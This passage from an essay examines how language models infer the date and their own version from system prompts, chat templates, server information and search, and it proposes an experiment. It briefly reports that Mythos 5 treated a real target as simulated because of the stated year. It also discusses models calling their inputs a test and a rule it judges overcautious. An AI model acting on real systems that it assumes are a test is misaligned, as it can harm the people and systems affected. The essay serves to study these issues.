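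The event in the notice is the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026, suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Opus 5's training data end before these events. Anthropic therefore instructs the model to confirm that they happened, explains that the notice is its only source for them, and tells it to search for newer information if it can. The notice works for one foreseeable question, but developers can't write one for every event after a cutoff.

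For other news, Anthropic's general rule is that Claude "neither confirms nor denies post-May 2026 claims it can't verify without search". This should prevent flat denials like ChatGPT's about Maduro's capture. The rule is sensible for surprising political news, where a false claim can do harm. It is too cautious for ordinary product names, because a claimed new version of a well-known model is very likely to be real. There, the model could give a probability and still recommend a search.

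The list of newest models needs regular updates. On 30 October it named Fable 5.1 as the latest Fable, and by 9 November Anthropic had changed that to Fable 5.2. The company also updates older models' prompts. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* names Fable 5.2 and describes Opus 4.7 as "from an earlier generation". This removes the model's assumption that it is the newest, which could lead it to adopt its successor's name after reading about it.

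Published prompts don't always show everything a model receives. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions it uses when search is on. Willison (2026), in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, notes that xAI's published prompts also lacked a line the company blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. xAI did publish the later instruction that told Grok to distrust outside sources about its identity.

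OpenAI, by contrast, was evidently adding the date itself in August 2025, so a developer who forgot to supply one would still get the right year. When Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through the API that month without a system prompt, it answered correctly. When he added the system prompt "speak french", it gave the same date in French. Willison objected to the lack of documentation because he wanted to know everything that reached the model.

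When people download a model and run it themselves, its developer can't add a line to the prompt on its own servers, but it can put information in the *chat template*, a file that formats conversations for the model. According to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates*, MiniMax's template for its M3 model includes a January 2026 cutoff, while Alibaba's API prompts give the cutoff of Qwen3.5 Plus only as 2026. Alibaba released that model in February 2026, so its training data can cover only a few weeks of the year. A model that assumed its training data covered all of 2026 would be too confident about the rest of the year.

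### Training for the same purpose

Training can reinforce these instructions. The Stanford researchers fine-tuned a model on dated system prompts, and Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned one on recent answers, but neither method teaches a model to expect a gap between its training cutoff and the date it is used. Developers could try to teach this with three kinds of examples. Some would give a date well after the cutoff, followed by search results about unfamiliar products, and reward the model for using those results normally. Others would give no date and reward a sensible estimate. A third group would include false dates and invented products, so that the model doesn't learn to accept everything. The dates should vary, or the model may memorise a new year. This is a proposal, and its effect on the implied year is especially uncertain.

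### Which source to trust for what

A model should rank its sources separately for each question, because a source that is excellent for one may be useless for another.

To identify its version, a model should rely first on deployment information, meaning what the software that runs the model reports about it. The provider's server has to load a particular set of weights, so the provider, unlike a web page, can know which model is answering. The name should come from the server when it handles the request, because a name recorded earlier can become false. Suppose a developer put "You are Gemini 3 Pro" in a system prompt in January 2026. The line would have become false on 9 March, when Google began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.1 Pro. In October, Google also redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

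Users can also be mistaken about which model they are talking to. Anthropic's safeguards send some questions meant for Fable to Opus 5 instead, on average in less than 5% of sessions. The user may then tell Opus 5 that it is Fable, because that is the model they selected. Anthropic explains this possibility in Opus 5's prompt, so Opus 5 can trust the prompt over the user's claim.

A clock supplied by the software should be the model's first source for the date. Several searches can narrow the date to a day or two, but a clock gives it in one line. It also helps with the first search, since the model can put the right year in the query or leave the year out.

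For events after its training cutoff, a model should trust search results over its stored knowledge, provided that the pages are recent and reliable. Search can also help the model answer questions about its abilities once it knows its name. Willison (2026) describes how Claude Code fetches pages from Anthropic's documentation when he asks about its features. Using the documentation avoids the memes and old news reports that misled Grok.

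### When the supplied information is false

An operator, the company that builds a product on a model, may want the model to use another name. For example, a shop might run its assistant on Claude and call it Ava. If the system prompt contains only "You are Ava", the model has a name for the conversation but no information about its version, and it should not conclude that the shop trained it. The problem is harder when an operator gives the model another model's name, as Lehr and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

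Providers could reduce the confusion by putting the model's true name in a part of the prompt that operators can't edit, much as OpenAI apparently did with the date. Some operators would object, since they may not want customers to know whose model they use. The model could still keep its true name private and use the one the operator assigned, as long as it didn't treat the assigned name as evidence of which model it is.

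Wrong dates raise a similar objection. More than a third of the years that the Stanford researchers put in OLMo 2's system prompt came before the model's 2023 training cutoff, so they could not have been the current year. The model with the dated training still gave most of them as the current year, which the researchers counted as a success. In ordinary use, this would make the model very easy to mislead.

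A reasonable estimate of the date offers some protection. Suppose that 1% of prompts contain a false date, and that false dates are spread evenly over 200 months. Gemini 3 Pro receives a date in February 2026, one of twelve months in which it expects equal use. The odds that the date is true are

(0.99 × 1/12) / (0.01 × 1/200) ≈ 1,650 to 1.

Now suppose the prompt gives a month in 2040, and the model thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is really being used then. The odds are about 50 to 1 that the date is false. A model that trusts its prompts equally in both cases should therefore accept the first date but doubt the second.

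This calculation can't catch a date that is plausible but wrong, such as a fixed line giving 2025 that an operator forgot to update, but search can. A reliable page from March 2026 shows that the stated date is too early, unless somebody has faked the whole environment. The model should then mention the disagreement and use the later date for anything important. An old page doesn't show that the stated date is too late, because old pages remain online.

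Some operators give a false date on purpose, for a history lesson or a test. The model can usually work with the assigned date without believing it. This matters most when the model's actions could affect real systems. Mythos 5, for example, used the year as a reason to treat a real target as simulated.

### A test that would separate date from search

It is often hard to tell what corrected a model. When Karpathy turned on Gemini 3's search tool, for example, the change may also have added a new system prompt. An experiment could separate the two by asking the same questions under four conditions:

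| | No search tool | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| No date in the prompt | Neither | Search only |
| Correct date in the prompt | Date only | Both |

Each question would start a new conversation, because an earlier answer could influence the next one. The prompts would leave out the model's name. Researchers would score four things:

1. *Stated year.* Does the model give the current year when asked?
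2. *Version.* Does it give its exact version, admit uncertainty, or name another model?
3. *Newer models.* Does it accept real models released after its cutoff and reject invented ones? The invented names are essential, since otherwise a model that believes everything would get a perfect score.
4. *Reasoning text.* Does it describe the date or the search results as fictional, simulated or part of a test?

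Search has two effects to measure, one when the model isn't given the date and one when it is. If the scores are *N* with neither, *D* with the date only, *S* with search only and *B* with both, these effects are *S* − *N* and *B* − *D*. For the stated year, *S* − *N* should be larger, because a model that already has the date has less to gain from search. For newer models, search should help with or without the date. Search should add little or nothing to the version score, and could lower it if models give their successors' names as their own.

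The test needs many repetitions. With 100 independent conversations in each condition and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions is about 14 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 7.

Researchers would also have to record whether the model searched, since a model with a search tool may not use it. A second set of runs could put the same pages in every model's context, which would separate whether a model searches from whether it accepts the results. Giving the model a wrong date in a further condition would show whether search can correct the error.

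Commercial services could make the comparison unreliable. If a provider adds the date without telling anyone, as OpenAI apparently did for GPT-5, the "neither" condition contains a date. Researchers could detect this if the model reliably gives the exact day without a search. If the service redirects some requests, two conditions might test different models, so researchers should run the conditions in mixed order over a short period and save the model identifier the service returns. Open models avoid both problems and usually let researchers read the full reasoning text.

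Three earlier studies have each run part of this test, but none compared all four conditions. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared models with and without a date in the prompt, but gave them no search results. Walters and colleagues compared models with and without search, but included the date in every prompt and asked about facts such as footballers' clubs. Lehr and colleagues tested GPT-4o with and without a system prompt that named it.

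Google has withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro, which would have been an obvious model to test, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is a good substitute for researchers who still have access to it. Its training cutoff is now almost two years old, so even if it allowed a full year for release and use, its estimate of today's date would be too early.
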